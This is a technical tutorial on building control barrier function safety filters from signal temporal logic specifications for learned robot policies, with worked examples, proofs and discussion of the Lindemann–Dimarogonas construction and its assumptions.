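# Turning signal temporal logic requirements into control barrier function safety filters for learned policies

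## What the filter does and the concepts it rests on

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements on quantities that vary continuously over time, such as a robot's position or the voltage in a circuit. Its formulas include explicit time intervals, so they can express deadlines ("reach the charger within 90 seconds") and durations ("stay there for 10 seconds"). A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it drives. It takes the controller's proposed action and outputs the closest action that meets a given constraint.

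Engineers combine signal temporal logic with control barrier functions when the controller is a learned policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, trained to map the robot's state to an action. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) point out in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* that rewarding a policy for satisfying a formula does not guarantee that any particular run will satisfy it, and that violations can occur throughout training. A filter enforces the formula from outside the policy, so its guarantee does not depend on what the policy has learned.

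### A robot with a deadline

A robot moves in a plane. Its state $x$ is its position and its action $u$ is its velocity, so $dx/dt = u$. It starts at $(0,0)$ and must be within 5 units of the point $(10,0)$ at some time between 5 and 15 seconds. The task comes from Lindemann and Dimarogonas's *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*. Their version has no learned policy, so this example adds one that proposes $u = (0,1)$ at every step, which moves the robot straight up at one unit per second. Without a filter, the robot moves away from the target and misses the deadline. The filter must change the policy's actions only as much as needed for the robot to meet the deadline.

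### Formulas and robustness

*Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced STL as a way to check signals. A later overview by Maler and Ničković, *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, gives a typical requirement from chip design: after a trigger rises, a signal's absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300. In that example, a simulation produces the signal and the formula determines whether it meets the requirement. A filter's task is harder because it must act while the signal is still unfolding.

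The smallest piece of a formula is a predicate, an elementary condition on the state. A predicate function $h(x)$ represents it, with $h(x) \ge 0$ exactly when the condition holds. For the robot,

$$h(x) = 5 - \|x - (10,0)\|,$$

which equals 5 at the centre of the target region, 0 on its edge and $-5$ at the start. "And", "or" and "not" combine predicates in the usual way, and three operators add time. At time $t$:

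- $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("always") holds if $\varphi$ holds at every time in $[t+a,\,t+b]$;
- $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ ("eventually") holds if $\varphi$ holds at some time in $[t+a,\,t+b]$;
- $\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]}\varphi_2$ ("until") holds if $\varphi_2$ holds at some time $t'$ in $[t+a,\,t+b]$ and $\varphi_1$ holds from $t$ until $t'$.

The robot's task is then $F_{[5,15]}(h(x) \ge 0)$, evaluated from time 0. "Eventually" and "always" can both be defined from "until". "Eventually $\varphi$" means "true until $\varphi$", and "always $\varphi$" means "not eventually not $\varphi$".

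Each interval is measured from the moment its operator is evaluated, so the intervals of nested operators add up. Yüksel and colleagues require a robot to recharge periodically with $G_{[0,210]}F_{[0,90]}(\text{Charger}_1 \vee \text{Charger}_2)$, which means that at each of the first 210 time steps, the robot must be at one of two chargers within the next 90 steps. Deciding whether the formula holds can therefore require 300 steps of signal, a length called the formula horizon. For the robot with the deadline, the horizon is 15 seconds.

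Authors define the endpoints of "until" differently. Lindemann and Dimarogonas require $\varphi_1$ at every instant from $t$ up to and including $t'$. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, exclude $t'$, and Maler and Ničković exclude both $t$ and $t'$. The choice seldom matters for a continuous path and a condition of the form $h \ge 0$, because if $h \ge 0$ holds right up to an instant, it also holds at that instant. It can matter for strict conditions. For example, "stay outside the zone until you are inside it" is a contradiction under the closed version, which requires being both outside and inside at $t'$, but it can be satisfied under the other two.

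A yes-or-no verdict hides how close a trajectory came to failing. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, are the usual reference for robustness, a number that is positive when a trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The rules follow the structure of the formula. A predicate has the robustness $h(x(t))$, and "not" flips the sign. "And" takes the minimum of its parts, "or" the maximum. "Always" is an "and" over time, so it takes the minimum over its interval; "eventually" takes the maximum. "Until" nests the two:

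$$\rho_{\varphi_1 U_{[a,b]} \varphi_2}(t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho_{\varphi_2}(t'),\ \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t']} \rho_{\varphi_1}(t'')\Big).$$

Suppose the robot drives along the horizontal axis at 0.5 units per second, turns around after 12 seconds and returns at the same speed.

| Time (s) | Position | Distance to (10,0) | $h(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 10 | −5 |
| 5 | (2.5, 0) | 7.5 | −2.5 |
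| 10 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | (6, 0) | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | (4.5, 0) | 5.5 | −0.5 |

The largest value of $h$ between 5 and 15 seconds is 1, at the turning point, so the task has robustness 1. The path could shift by up to one unit in any direction and still satisfy the formula. If the task were to stay in the region throughout, $G_{[5,15]}(h(x) \ge 0)$, the same path's robustness would be the minimum of $h$ over that interval, $-2.5$. The policy's own path, straight up from the origin, is already $\sqrt{125} \approx 11.2$ units from the target at 5 seconds and only gets farther away, so its robustness for $F_{[5,15]}(h(x)\ge 0)$ is about $-6.2$.

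Robustness has the same units as $h$. Doubling $h$ doubles the robustness without changing which trajectories pass, and a minimum over one predicate in metres and another in degrees compares unlike quantities unless they are scaled first. Robustness also does not measure timing margins. The robot in the table enters the region at 10 seconds, five seconds before the deadline, but its robustness of 1 does not reflect those five seconds. Tumova and colleagues point to a separate notion, temporal robustness, for tolerance to delays.

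### Staying inside a set

Barrier methods replace a question about whole trajectories with a condition on the action at each instant. They normally assume a control-affine system,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + g(x)u,$$

where $f$ describes how the state moves with zero input and $g$ describes what the input adds. The input may enter only linearly, although $f$ and $g$ can be as nonlinear as they like. For the robot, $f = 0$ and $g$ is the identity matrix.

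A set is forward invariant under a controller if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. To obtain this property, take a function $b(x)$ and let the allowed set be the states where $b(x) \ge 0$. Also choose a class-$\mathcal{K}$ function $\alpha$, meaning one that is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero; $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$ with $\gamma > 0$ and $\alpha(r) = r^2$ are common choices. The barrier condition for a fixed set is

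$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(b(x)).$$

The left side is the rate at which $b$ changes under the input $u$. The condition allows $b$ to fall quickly well inside the set, only slowly near the edge, and not at all on the edge, where $\alpha(b) = 0$. For example, with $\alpha(r) = r/2$, $b$ can fall by at most 1 per second where $b = 2$ and by at most 0.1 per second where $b = 0.2$.

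If the allowed set itself moves, $b$ depends on time as well, and its rate of change gains a term:

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha(b(x,t)).$$

A shrinking set has $\partial b/\partial t < 0$, and the input must make up for it.

For $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$ the proof that this keeps $b$ non-negative takes three lines. Write $\eta(t) = b(x(t),t)$ for the value of the barrier along the trajectory. The condition and its consequences are

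$$\dot\eta + \gamma\eta \ge 0,$$
$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\gamma t}\eta\big) = e^{\gamma t}(\dot\eta + \gamma\eta) \ge 0,$$
$$\eta(t) \ge e^{-\gamma t}\eta(0) \ge 0.$$

Yüksel and colleagues use this argument, with an extra term for a filter that may break its constraint slightly. Lindemann and Dimarogonas cover a general $\alpha$ by comparing $\eta$ with the solution of $\dot z = -\alpha(z)$ that starts from the same value. The value $\eta$ cannot fall below that solution, and the solution cannot cross zero, because $z = 0$ is also a solution and two solutions never cross when $\alpha$ is locally Lipschitz (has no infinitely steep changes).

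The proof assumes that the robot starts with $b \ge 0$, that the condition holds at every instant, and that the controller varies regularly enough with the state for the trajectory to exist and be unique. A digital controller computes an action at each sampling time and holds it until the next. It checks the condition only at those times, so the proof does not cover the intervals between them.

There must also be an input that meets the barrier condition. Lindemann and Dimarogonas distinguish candidate barriers from valid ones. With a candidate barrier, every allowed starting point has some continuous path that stays in the allowed set. A valid barrier also requires that, at every allowed state and time, the actual system has an admissible input that satisfies the barrier condition. Even the weaker candidate property can fail while the allowed set is never empty, which makes the failure easy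 to miss. For example, if the set consists of two disconnected regions and the one containing the robot shrinks to nothing, the robot cannot reach the other region without leaving the set.

### When the input does not show up

The barrier condition constrains $u$ only if $u$ appears in it, and for many machines it does not. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, gives the example of an object whose input is its acceleration, $\ddot{x} = u$, with the constraint function $h = -x_1$ on its position $x_1$. The derivative of $h$ is minus the velocity, so $u$ appears only after a second differentiation. The number of differentiations needed for $u$ to appear is the relative degree, and the plain barrier condition requires a relative degree of one.

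The running example meets that requirement everywhere except at $(10,0)$, since the velocity is the input and the distance to $(10,0)$ has a gradient of length one at every other point. The car modelled in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does not meet it, because the inputs are linear and angular acceleration, and neither appears in the first derivative of the car's distance to the track boundary. One standard remedy is a high-order barrier. For relative degree two, it defines a second function $h_1 = \dot h + \alpha_1(h)$ and imposes the barrier condition on $h_1$. The protected set is then the set of states where $h$ and $h_1$ are both non-negative. This construction ignores input limits, so in the car example the protected set includes many states from which the car, with its bounded accelerations, cannot stay within its constraints.

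### The filter as a quadratic program

The filter can now take its general form. Let $u_{\text{prop}}$ be the policy's proposed action. The applied action is the solution of

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\partial b}{\partial x}^{\top}\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \frac{\partial b}{\partial t} \ge -\alpha(b(x,t)).$$

The state and the time are known when the filter runs, so $u$ is the only unknown. Since $u$ enters the constraint linearly, the filter's optimisation problem is a quadratic program (QP), a type that a computer can solve at every control step. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) notes that it has at most one solution, because the cost is strongly convex and the constraint is affine. The constraint divides the space of actions in two along a straight boundary. The filter leaves a proposed action on the permitted side unchanged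 and moves any other to the nearest point on the boundary.

If the inputs have no limits, the solution even has a formula. Let $a$ be the margin by which the proposed action meets the constraint, negative if it fails. Adapted to a moving set, the expression that Wang and colleagues give for a fixed one reads

$$u = u_{\text{prop}} + \lambda\, g(x)^{\top}\frac{\partial b}{\partial x}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{-a}{\|g(x)^{\top}\,\partial b/\partial x\|^2}\right),$$

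for states where the denominator is not zero.

For the robot, Lindemann and Dimarogonas use $b(x,t) = 10 - t/3 - \|x - (10,0)\|$, which is nonnegative on a disc around the target whose radius shrinks from 10 at the start to 5 at the deadline. At time 0 the robot is on the edge of the disc, so $b = 0$. The gradient of $b$ is $(1,0)$, its time derivative is $-1/3$, and the constraint reduces to $u_1 \ge 1/3$, where $u_1$ is the horizontal component of the action. The policy proposes $(0,1)$ and the filter applies $(1/3, 1)$, which leaves the upward motion unchanged and adds rightward motion at the speed of the disc's edge.

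Now suppose the robot is ahead of schedule, at $(4,0)$ after 6 seconds. The disc has radius 8, the distance is 6, and $b = 2$. With $\alpha(r) = r/2$, the constraint becomes $u_1 \ge -2/3$. The filter leaves the proposal $(0,1)$ unchanged, and it would also leave a retreat at half a unit per second unchanged.

The filtered action is "closest" only in the sense that it minimises the change to the policy's action at one instant, for a particular $b$, and not the damage to the policy's task over the whole run. A robot that went straight up for five seconds and then moved quickly across to the target would also satisfy the STL formula, but this barrier rules out that path from the start.

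The cost function varies across the literature. Tumova and colleagues measure distance from a reference input, which may be zero. Lindemann and Dimarogonas minimise the weighted size of the input, which is equivalent to filtering a policy that always outputs zero. Yüksel and colleagues solve for the smallest correction and add it to the policy's output, which is the same problem in different variables.

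The invariance proof requires that the QP have a solution and that the solution vary smoothly enough with the state. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the solution is Lipschitz continuous. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that actuator limits can conflict with the barrier constraint and leave the QP without a solution.

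### Why a deadline needs a moving set

Tumova and colleagues match fixed barriers to formulas that require a condition to hold forever. A fixed barrier cannot enforce a deadline, as the running example shows. Take any fixed $b(x)$ whose allowed set contains the start. If the robot stands still, $b$ does not change, and a rate of zero satisfies the condition wherever $b \ge 0$. The filter therefore lets a policy wait at $(0,0)$ without correction, at second 14 as well as at second 1. Using the target region as the fixed set does not help, because the robot starts outside it and invariance covers only trajectories that start inside.

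With the shrinking disc, the condition for standing still becomes $-1/3 \ge -\alpha(b)$. For $\alpha(r) = r/2$, the robot may stand still only while $b$ is at least $2/3$. Below that value, the filter makes it move. Yüksel and colleagues make the same distinction, using a stationary set for safety and a set that can shrink for reaching a region.

This problem has partial solutions. If $\alpha$ also takes negative arguments, the barrier condition applies outside the set and pushes the state towards it. With $\alpha(r) = \gamma r$, the robot's guarantee is then $h(x(t)) \ge -5e^{-\gamma t}$. This bound approaches zero but never reaches it, so it doesn't guarantee that the robot reaches the set. Wang and colleagues cite modified conditions that bound the arrival time. But all these conditions require $h$ to rise at every moment until arrival, so the robot cannot pause or back away, even when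 it has plenty of time left.

Malik (2026), in *Time-Invariant Control Barrier Functions for Bounded STL Safety*, argues that a fixed set is enough for a bounded "always". In his example, two robots, each with a top speed of 1 metre per second, must stay at least 1 metre apart for the next 0.35 seconds. They can close at most 0.7 metres in that time, so a fixed separation threshold of 1.7 metres suffices. This reasoning is sound, but the general theorem adds less than it seems to, because it assumes a class-$\mathcal{K}$ bound on how fast any admissible input can reduce $h$. Such a bound is zero at the boundary, so under it no input could cause a violation, even without a filter. Malik's fragment of STL also has no "eventually", so his result does not weaken the case against using fixed sets for deadlines.

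All the filters so far are barrier filters. Their designer accounts for the future beforehand, through $b$, so the computation at each step uses only the current state and time. Predictive filters, the other family, use a model online to search for a future trajectory that meets the requirement, and correct the proposed action if it leaves no such trajectory. Wang and colleagues call this an implicit certificate, because no formula describes the safe set and a state belongs to it if the optimisation has a solution. A predictive filter doesn't need an explicit $b$, but it must solve a larger optimisation at every step.

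## Building a time-varying barrier from a formula

The shrinking disc in the running example works because its radius falls to 5 by the deadline. In 2019 Lindemann and Dimarogonas published rules for choosing such sets for a class of formulas. Their procedure builds one barrier for each elementary condition, combines the barriers into a single function, and removes each one from that function when its time interval ends.

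### Which formulas qualify

The permitted fragment has two layers. The inner layer contains conditions without time, where $\mu$ is a predicate:

$$\psi ::= \text{True} \mid \mu \mid \neg\mu \mid \psi_1 \wedge \psi_2.$$

The outer layer puts one temporal operator around such conditions and joins the results with "and":

$$\varphi ::= G_{[a,b]}\psi \mid F_{[a,b]}\psi \mid \psi_1 U_{[a,b]}\psi_2 \mid \varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2.$$

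The fragment includes requirements such as "be near the charger and face north at some time in the next minute". Negation may only apply directly to a predicate, and the construction handles it by replacing $h$ with $-h$. This differs from true negation on the boundary $h = 0$, where $-h \ge 0$ holds but "not $\mu$" does not. A small margin removes the difference. The fragment has no "or" and no nested temporal operators, which excludes the periodic recharging task of Yüksel and colleagues. Later work extends the fragment, including *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (2025).

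### One rule for each operator

Each elementary barrier has the form that Tumova and colleagues use in their tutorial,

$$b(x,t) = h(x) + \gamma(t).$$

Here $h$ is the predicate function, and the time function $\gamma$ gives the amount by which the state may miss the condition at time $t$. When $\gamma$ is positive, the allowed set is larger than the target region. When $\gamma$ is zero, the two coincide, and when $\gamma$ is negative, the allowed set contains only states that meet the condition with some margin.

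If $b(x,t) \ge 0$ and $\gamma(t) \le 0$, then $h(x) \ge -\gamma(t) \ge 0$, so the condition holds at time $t$. The rules therefore only have to fix when $\gamma$ must be zero or below:

| Formula | Requirement on the time function |
|---|---|
| $G_{[a,b]}\mu$ | $\gamma(t) \le 0$ at every $t$ in $[a,b]$ |
| $F_{[a,b]}\mu$ | $\gamma(t) \le 0$ at one or more $t$ in $[a,b]$ |
| $\mu_1 U_{[a,b]}\mu_2$ | $\gamma_2(t') \le 0$ at some $t'$ in $[a,b]$, and $\gamma_1(t) \le 0$ at every $t$ from 0 to $t'$ |

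In every case the starting state must also be allowed, $b(x(0),0) \ge 0$.

The "until" rule needs two barriers, one for each condition. The rule printed in the 2019 paper requires the first condition only from $a$ to $t'$, although the paper's semantics requires it from time 0. With an interval of $[5,15]$, this would let the robot violate the first condition for the first five seconds. *Barrier Function-based Collaborative Control of Multiple Robots under Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2021) gives the corrected rule, which the table follows.

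For the robot with the deadline, the allowance is $\gamma(t) = 5 - t/3$. Adding it to $h$ gives the shrinking disc's barrier, $b(x,t) = 10 - t/3 - \|x - (10,0)\|$, which is 0 at the start. At 15 seconds, $\gamma = 0$ and $b(x,15) = 5 - \|x-(10,0)\| = h(x)$. If the filter has kept $b$ non-negative until then, the robot is within 5 units of the target at 15 seconds. That time is in the interval $[5,15]$, so $F_{[5,15]}(h(x) \ge 0)$ holds.

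This barrier is stricter than the formula. The formula allows the robot to arrive at any time between 5 and 15 seconds, but the barrier requires it to be in the region at second 15. A robot that enters at second 8 has completed the task, but the filter still requires it to be in the region at second 15.

### Joining conditions with "and"

Several conditions hold together when the smallest of their barriers is non-negative. The minimum has kinks, though, where two barriers are equal and the gradient jumps from one to the other. To keep a gradient everywhere, Lindemann and Dimarogonas replace the minimum of $p$ barriers with a smooth function:

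$$b(x,t) = -\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{p} e^{-b_i(x,t)}\right).$$

This smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum. The sum is at least its largest term, $e^{-\min_i b_i}$, and taking $-\ln$ of both sides gives $b \le \min_i b_i$. Therefore, if $b \ge 0$, every $b_i$ is non-negative. The same formula combines the predicates inside one temporal operator and also combines the temporal operators with each other.

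The filter still has only one constraint. Differentiating the smooth minimum gives a weighted average of the individual gradients,

$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial x} = \sum_i w_i \frac{\partial b_i}{\partial x}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-b_i}}{\sum_j e^{-b_j}},$$

and the time derivative averages in the same way. The barrier closest to violation gets the largest weight.

The second example in the 2019 paper adds a constraint to the robot's task: from second 5 to second 15, it must stay within 10 units of $(10,5)$. The full formula is

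$$F_{[5,15]}(\|x-(10,0)\| \le 5) \;\wedge\; G_{[5,15]}(\|x-(10,5)\| \le 10).$$

The robot starts about 11.2 units from $(10,5)$, so it has five seconds to get inside the second region. The policy's path goes straight up and reaches $(0,5)$ at second 5, exactly 10 units from $(10,5)$. Immediately after that, the robot would be too far away.

The two barriers in the paper are

$$b_1 = 20 - t - \|x-(10,0)\|, \qquad b_2 = 9 + 11e^{-0.4796t} - \|x-(10,5)\|.$$

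The allowance in $b_1$ is $15 - t$, which reaches zero at 15 seconds. In $b_2$ it is $11e^{-0.4796t} - 1$, which reaches zero at 5 seconds and is negative afterwards, as the rule for "always" requires.

The smooth minimum required a change to the first barrier, which is now $20 - t$ instead of $10 - t/3$. With the old version, $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 \approx 8.8$ at the start, so the smooth minimum is $-\ln(1 + e^{-8.8}) \approx -0.00015$. The robot would start slightly outside the allowed set, and the invariance proof would not apply. With the new version, the two values are 10 and about 8.8, and their smooth minimum is about 8.6.

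At that first instant the weights are about 0.23 and 0.77, the combined gradient is about $(0.92, 0.34)$ and the combined time derivative is about $-4.27$. With $\alpha(r) = r/2$ the constraint comes to roughly

$$0.92\,u_1 + 0.34\,u_2 \ge -0.005.$$

The policy's proposal $(0,1)$ makes the left side of the inequality 0.34, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Standing still would barely satisfy the inequality, even though $b$ is large, because the exponential in $b_2$ initially falls by more than 5 units per second.

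### What the smooth minimum costs

The smooth minimum can lie well below the true one. Each of the $p$ terms in the sum is at most $e^{-\min_i b_i}$, which gives

$$\min_i b_i - \ln p \;\le\; b \;\le\; \min_i b_i.$$

The loss is largest when all the barriers are equal. Suppose two barriers are both at 0.5, so that the robot meets both conditions with half a unit to spare. Their combination is

$$-\ln(2e^{-0.5}) = 0.5 - \ln 2 \approx -0.19,$$

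and the filter treats an acceptable state as forbidden. With ten barriers the loss can reach 2.3 units.

A sharpness parameter $\eta > 0$ reduces it. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Functions for Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, use

$$b(x,t) = -\frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(\sum_{i=1}^{p} e^{-\eta b_i(x,t)}\right),$$

which approaches the true minimum as $\eta$ grows and never exceeds it for any $\eta$. The largest possible loss is now $(\ln p)/\eta$. For the two barriers at 0.5, $\eta = 10$ gives about 0.43, and any $\eta$ above about 1.4 makes the combination positive. The starting state sets a minimum for $\eta$ in the same way, since every individual barrier can be positive there while the combination is negative.

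The 2019 formula is the case $\eta = 1$, which makes the loss depend on the units. With two equal barriers, the loss is 0.69 metres if the designer measures distance in metres, and 0.69 centimetres if in centimetres. The drawback of a very large $\eta$ is that the gradient swings from one barrier's direction to another's within a narrow band of states, and a controller that samples at fixed times can step across that band.

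Other authors keep the true minimum and handle its kinks directly. Marchesini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based Planning Under STL Specifications*, use nonsmooth analysis, which replaces the missing gradient at a kink with the set of nearby gradients. *STL-GCS* (2026) imposes the barrier condition on every active smooth component separately. This avoids the loss of $\ln p$ and keeps the constraints linear in $u$. But the filter must then meet several constraints at once, including some for barriers that are far from violation, and the paper describes the condition as conservative.

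### Removing a barrier when its interval ends

A barrier that stays in the combination forever can make the task impossible. Lindemann and Dimarogonas give the example

$$F_{[5,15]}(\|x\| \le 10) \;\wedge\; G_{[55,60]}(\|x-(100,100)\| \le 10).$$

The robot must visit a disc around the origin by second 15 and be in a disc around $(100,100)$ from second 55. It can easily do this by visiting one disc and then the other. But if the first barrier shrinks to its disc and stays active, the robot must be in both discs at second 55. The allowed set is then empty, because the centres are 141 units apart and the discs don't overlap.

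They solve this by deleting each $b_i$ from the sum at the end of its operator's interval. In the example, both barriers are active for the first 15 seconds, and only the second barrier remains active until 60 seconds. The formula fixes all the removal times in advance. The combined function jumps upwards at each removal, because deleting a positive term from the sum raises $-\ln$ of the sum. Every state allowed just before a removal is therefore still allowed just after it, so the designer can prove invariance separately on each interval between removals and chain the results.

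Marchesini and colleagues generalize this into a requirement that, at a switching time, the set just before the switch must lie inside the set just after it. A robot's state cannot change instantly, so a sudden contraction of the set could leave the robot outside it whatever the controller does.

They also remove barriers to recover some of the freedom in "eventually". Their $\gamma$ falls linearly until an arrival time that the designer may choose anywhere in $[a,b]$, and the barrier may disappear after that time. In the running example, a designer could choose arrival at second 8 and remove the barrier then, leaving the policy unconstrained for the remaining seven seconds. Because the designer fixes the arrival time in advance, the barrier does not disappear earlier if the robot arrives earlier.

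### How fast the allowance should fall

The rules allow many choices of $\gamma$. For "eventually", $\gamma$ can be any function that starts high enough and reaches zero in time. The choice determines how early the filter starts correcting the policy's actions and how large the corrections must be. Here are four designs for the robot's original task, each described by the radius of its allowed disc.

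| Allowance $\gamma(t)$ | Radius at 0 s | 5 s | 10 s | 15 s | Fastest inward speed of the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 - t/3$ | 10 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 5 | 0.33 |
| $6e^{-0.1195t} - 1$ | 10 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5 | 0.72, at the start |
| $15 - t$ | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| $5 - t$, removed at 5 s | 10 | 5 | none | none | 1 |

A robot on the edge of the disc must move inward at least as fast as the edge does. The linear design in the first row requires the same speed throughout. The exponential one starts and ends at the same radii as the linear one, but requires more than twice the linear design's speed at the start and about a third of it near the deadline. Lindemann and Dimarogonas used exponentials in their 2020 construction. A year later they switched to piecewise linear functions, because an exponential can require larger inputs and is more likely to saturate the actuators. They also found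 that the parameters of the piecewise linear functions took less time to compute.

The third design tightens late. With $\alpha(r) = r/2$, the filter does not change the policy's action for about 5.6 seconds, while the robot drives straight up, whereas under the first design it changes the action from the first step. By then the robot is 11.5 units from the target instead of 10, and the edge is moving inward at one unit per second. A design that tightens late therefore restricts the policy less at first but requires a faster and larger correction afterwards.

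In the 2021 construction, the designer picks a robustness $r > 0$ to guarantee, a starting allowance large enough to include the initial state, and a final allowance below $-r$. The final allowance must still be high enough that some state satisfies $h(x) + \gamma \ge 0$. The allowance falls linearly to its final value and then stays constant. It reaches that value at the end of the interval for "eventually" and at the beginning for "always".

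The paper's worked case is $G_{[7.5,10]}(\|x\| < 5)$ from the starting point $(5,5)$, where $h \approx -2.07$. With $r = 0.25$, the allowance falls from 2.5 to $-0.5$ over 7.5 seconds. The barrier starts at about 0.43, and from 7.5 seconds onwards it keeps the robot within 4.5 units of the origin, half a unit closer than the task requires. In the running example, the allowance ends at zero, so the robot may finish on the edge of the region with robustness 0. Changing that allowance to $5.5 - 0.4t$ would guarantee a robustness of 0.5 and start the robot half a unit inside the disc, but the edge would then have to move at 0.4 units per second.

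With several barriers, the designer has to choose the allowances together. Suppose the robot starts at the origin in the task with the discs around the origin and $(100,100)$. An initial allowance of about 131 for the second disc is enough to include the start. But if that allowance falls linearly to zero by second 55, the allowed region around $(100,100)$ no longer touches the disc around the origin by second 15, when the robot has to be in that disc. The initial allowance must therefore be at least about 167, and slightly more to cover the loss from the smooth minimum.

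Lindemann and Dimarogonas run an optimisation before the robot starts to find the sharpness and the allowances that give the largest guaranteed robustness. The starting state must be in the allowed set, and the set must be non-empty just before each removal. Checking only these moments is enough because the set shrinks between removals, so if it is non-empty at the end of an interval, it was non-empty throughout. The optimisation is nonconvex, so a solver may return a poor solution or fail to find one that exists.

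None of this accounts for what the machine can do. In *On Uniformly Time-Varying Control Barrier Functions*, Wiltz and Dimarogonas (2025) start with a fixed barrier that captures the system's dynamic capabilities and add a function of time that moves the constraint. They derive conditions under which the sum is still a barrier. A designer who meets these conditions can change the timing without rebuilding the fixed part.

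### The theorem and its assumptions

The main theorem of the 2019 paper states that the controller satisfies the formula if $b$ follows the rules above, the robot starts with $b \ge 0$, and $b$ is a candidate barrier on every interval between removals. As in the basic invariance result, $f$ and $g$ must be locally Lipschitz. The theorem also makes three numbered assumptions:

- **Bounded trajectories.** Satisfying the formula must confine the state to a bounded region. A designer can always add "always stay within distance $C$ of the origin" for some large $C$.
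- **Unlimited inputs and full actuation.** The input may take any value in $\mathbb{R}^m$, and the matrix $g(x)g(x)^{\top}$ must be positive definite at every state.
- **Regular sets.** Between removals, the allowed set must either only grow or only shrink. If it shrinks, the gradient of $b$ may vanish only at states that are still allowed at the end of the interval.

The second assumption is the most restrictive. It lets the controller choose

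$$u = g(x)^{\top}\big(g(x)g(x)^{\top}\big)^{-1}\big(-f(x) + v\big),$$

which cancels the system's own motion and leaves $dx/dt = v$ for any velocity $v$ whatsoever. Wherever the gradient of $b$ is non-zero, some $v$ increases $b$ as fast as the barrier condition demands, and the QP has a solution. The running example qualifies, provided that the robot has no top speed. A car with acceleration as its input does not. Full actuation requires at least as many inputs as state variables, and with limited inputs even a fully actuated robot may be unable to keep up with the set.

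The third assumption deals with states where the gradient is zero. There the input disappears from the barrier condition, which reduces to $\partial b/\partial t \ge -\alpha(b)$, and no action can help if this fails. For this case the theorem has a separate control law. If the gradient has vanished at any time since the last removal, the controller stops using the QP and applies

$$u = -g(x)^{\top}\big(g(x)g(x)^{\top}\big)^{-1}f(x)$$

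until the next removal. This holds the robot still. It is safe because the set is either growing, in which case the current state stays allowed, or shrinking towards a final set that already contains the current state. At most one such change of controller happens between removals, so the system cannot chatter between the two laws.

In the example with the added "always" constraint, the gradients of the two barriers point in opposite directions along the line between the two centres, and at one point they cancel. At the deadline this point is about $(10, 0.5)$, well inside both regions, so a robot that stops there satisfies the formula. (Distance also has no gradient at the exact centre of a disc, so the paper's examples need slight smoothing there to fit its own definition of a barrier.)

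The assumption does exclude formulas that a user would expect to be routine. Lindemann and Dimarogonas give

$$G_{[0,15]}(\|x-(50,50)\| \ge 15) \;\wedge\; F_{[5,15]}(\|x-(90,90)\| \le 10),$$

which is to reach a region while avoiding a round obstacle. When the robot is on the far side of the obstacle from the target, the "eventually" barrier pulls it forward and the "always" barrier pushes it straight back. At 1.2 seconds, the two effects cancel near $(38,38)$ for their choice of barrier. A robot at that point cannot simply wait, because the set is shrinking towards the target and will leave it behind. The QP may then have no solution.

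Their later papers remove the need for the separate control law by restricting the predicates. If every $h$ is concave, as it is for "be within a given distance of a point", the combined $b$ is concave too, so its gradient can vanish only where $b$ is largest. The input has no effect there, but the offline optimisation keeps that largest value above a positive constant $\chi$, and a sufficiently steep $\alpha$ then makes $-\alpha(b)$ low enough for the barrier condition to hold anyway. The guarantee does not cover the obstacle task, because "stay at least 15 units away from a point" is not concave. In their 2021 experiment with three wheeled robots, they handled collisions separately, with a repulsive force between robots less than 0.65 metres apart.

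### The five-robot simulation

Lindemann and Dimarogonas tested the 2019 method on five simulated omnidirectional robots, each with three driven wheels. A single formula specified the whole team's tasks over 90 seconds. Robots 1 and 2 had to meet between seconds 10 and 30, go to separate places between seconds 25 and 50, and meet near $(70,70)$ at some point before second 90. Robot 3 had to stay in one area until it had turned to a given orientation, then meet robot 2 and finish near the centre of the workspace. Robot 4 had to hold its position until robot 5 came to take over. The formula also included an "always" condition on the workspace boundary.

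The simulated robots satisfied the formula. The combined barrier stayed non-negative and jumped at 25, 30 and 50 seconds, when the method removed barriers whose intervals had ended. Solving the QP took 5 milliseconds on average on a two-core 1.8 GHz computer, within the 10 milliseconds available at a sampling rate of 100 Hz. The QP is quick to solve, even with 15 state variables and a formula of this length, because it has one constraint and its only unknown is the current input.

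The simulation is limited evidence that the method is reliable. It covers a single scenario, with the exact model and unlimited wheel speed that the theorem assumes. The authors built collision avoidance into the dynamics as a repulsive force instead of including it in the formula, so the run does not test the kind of avoidance constraint that causes problems for the gradient.

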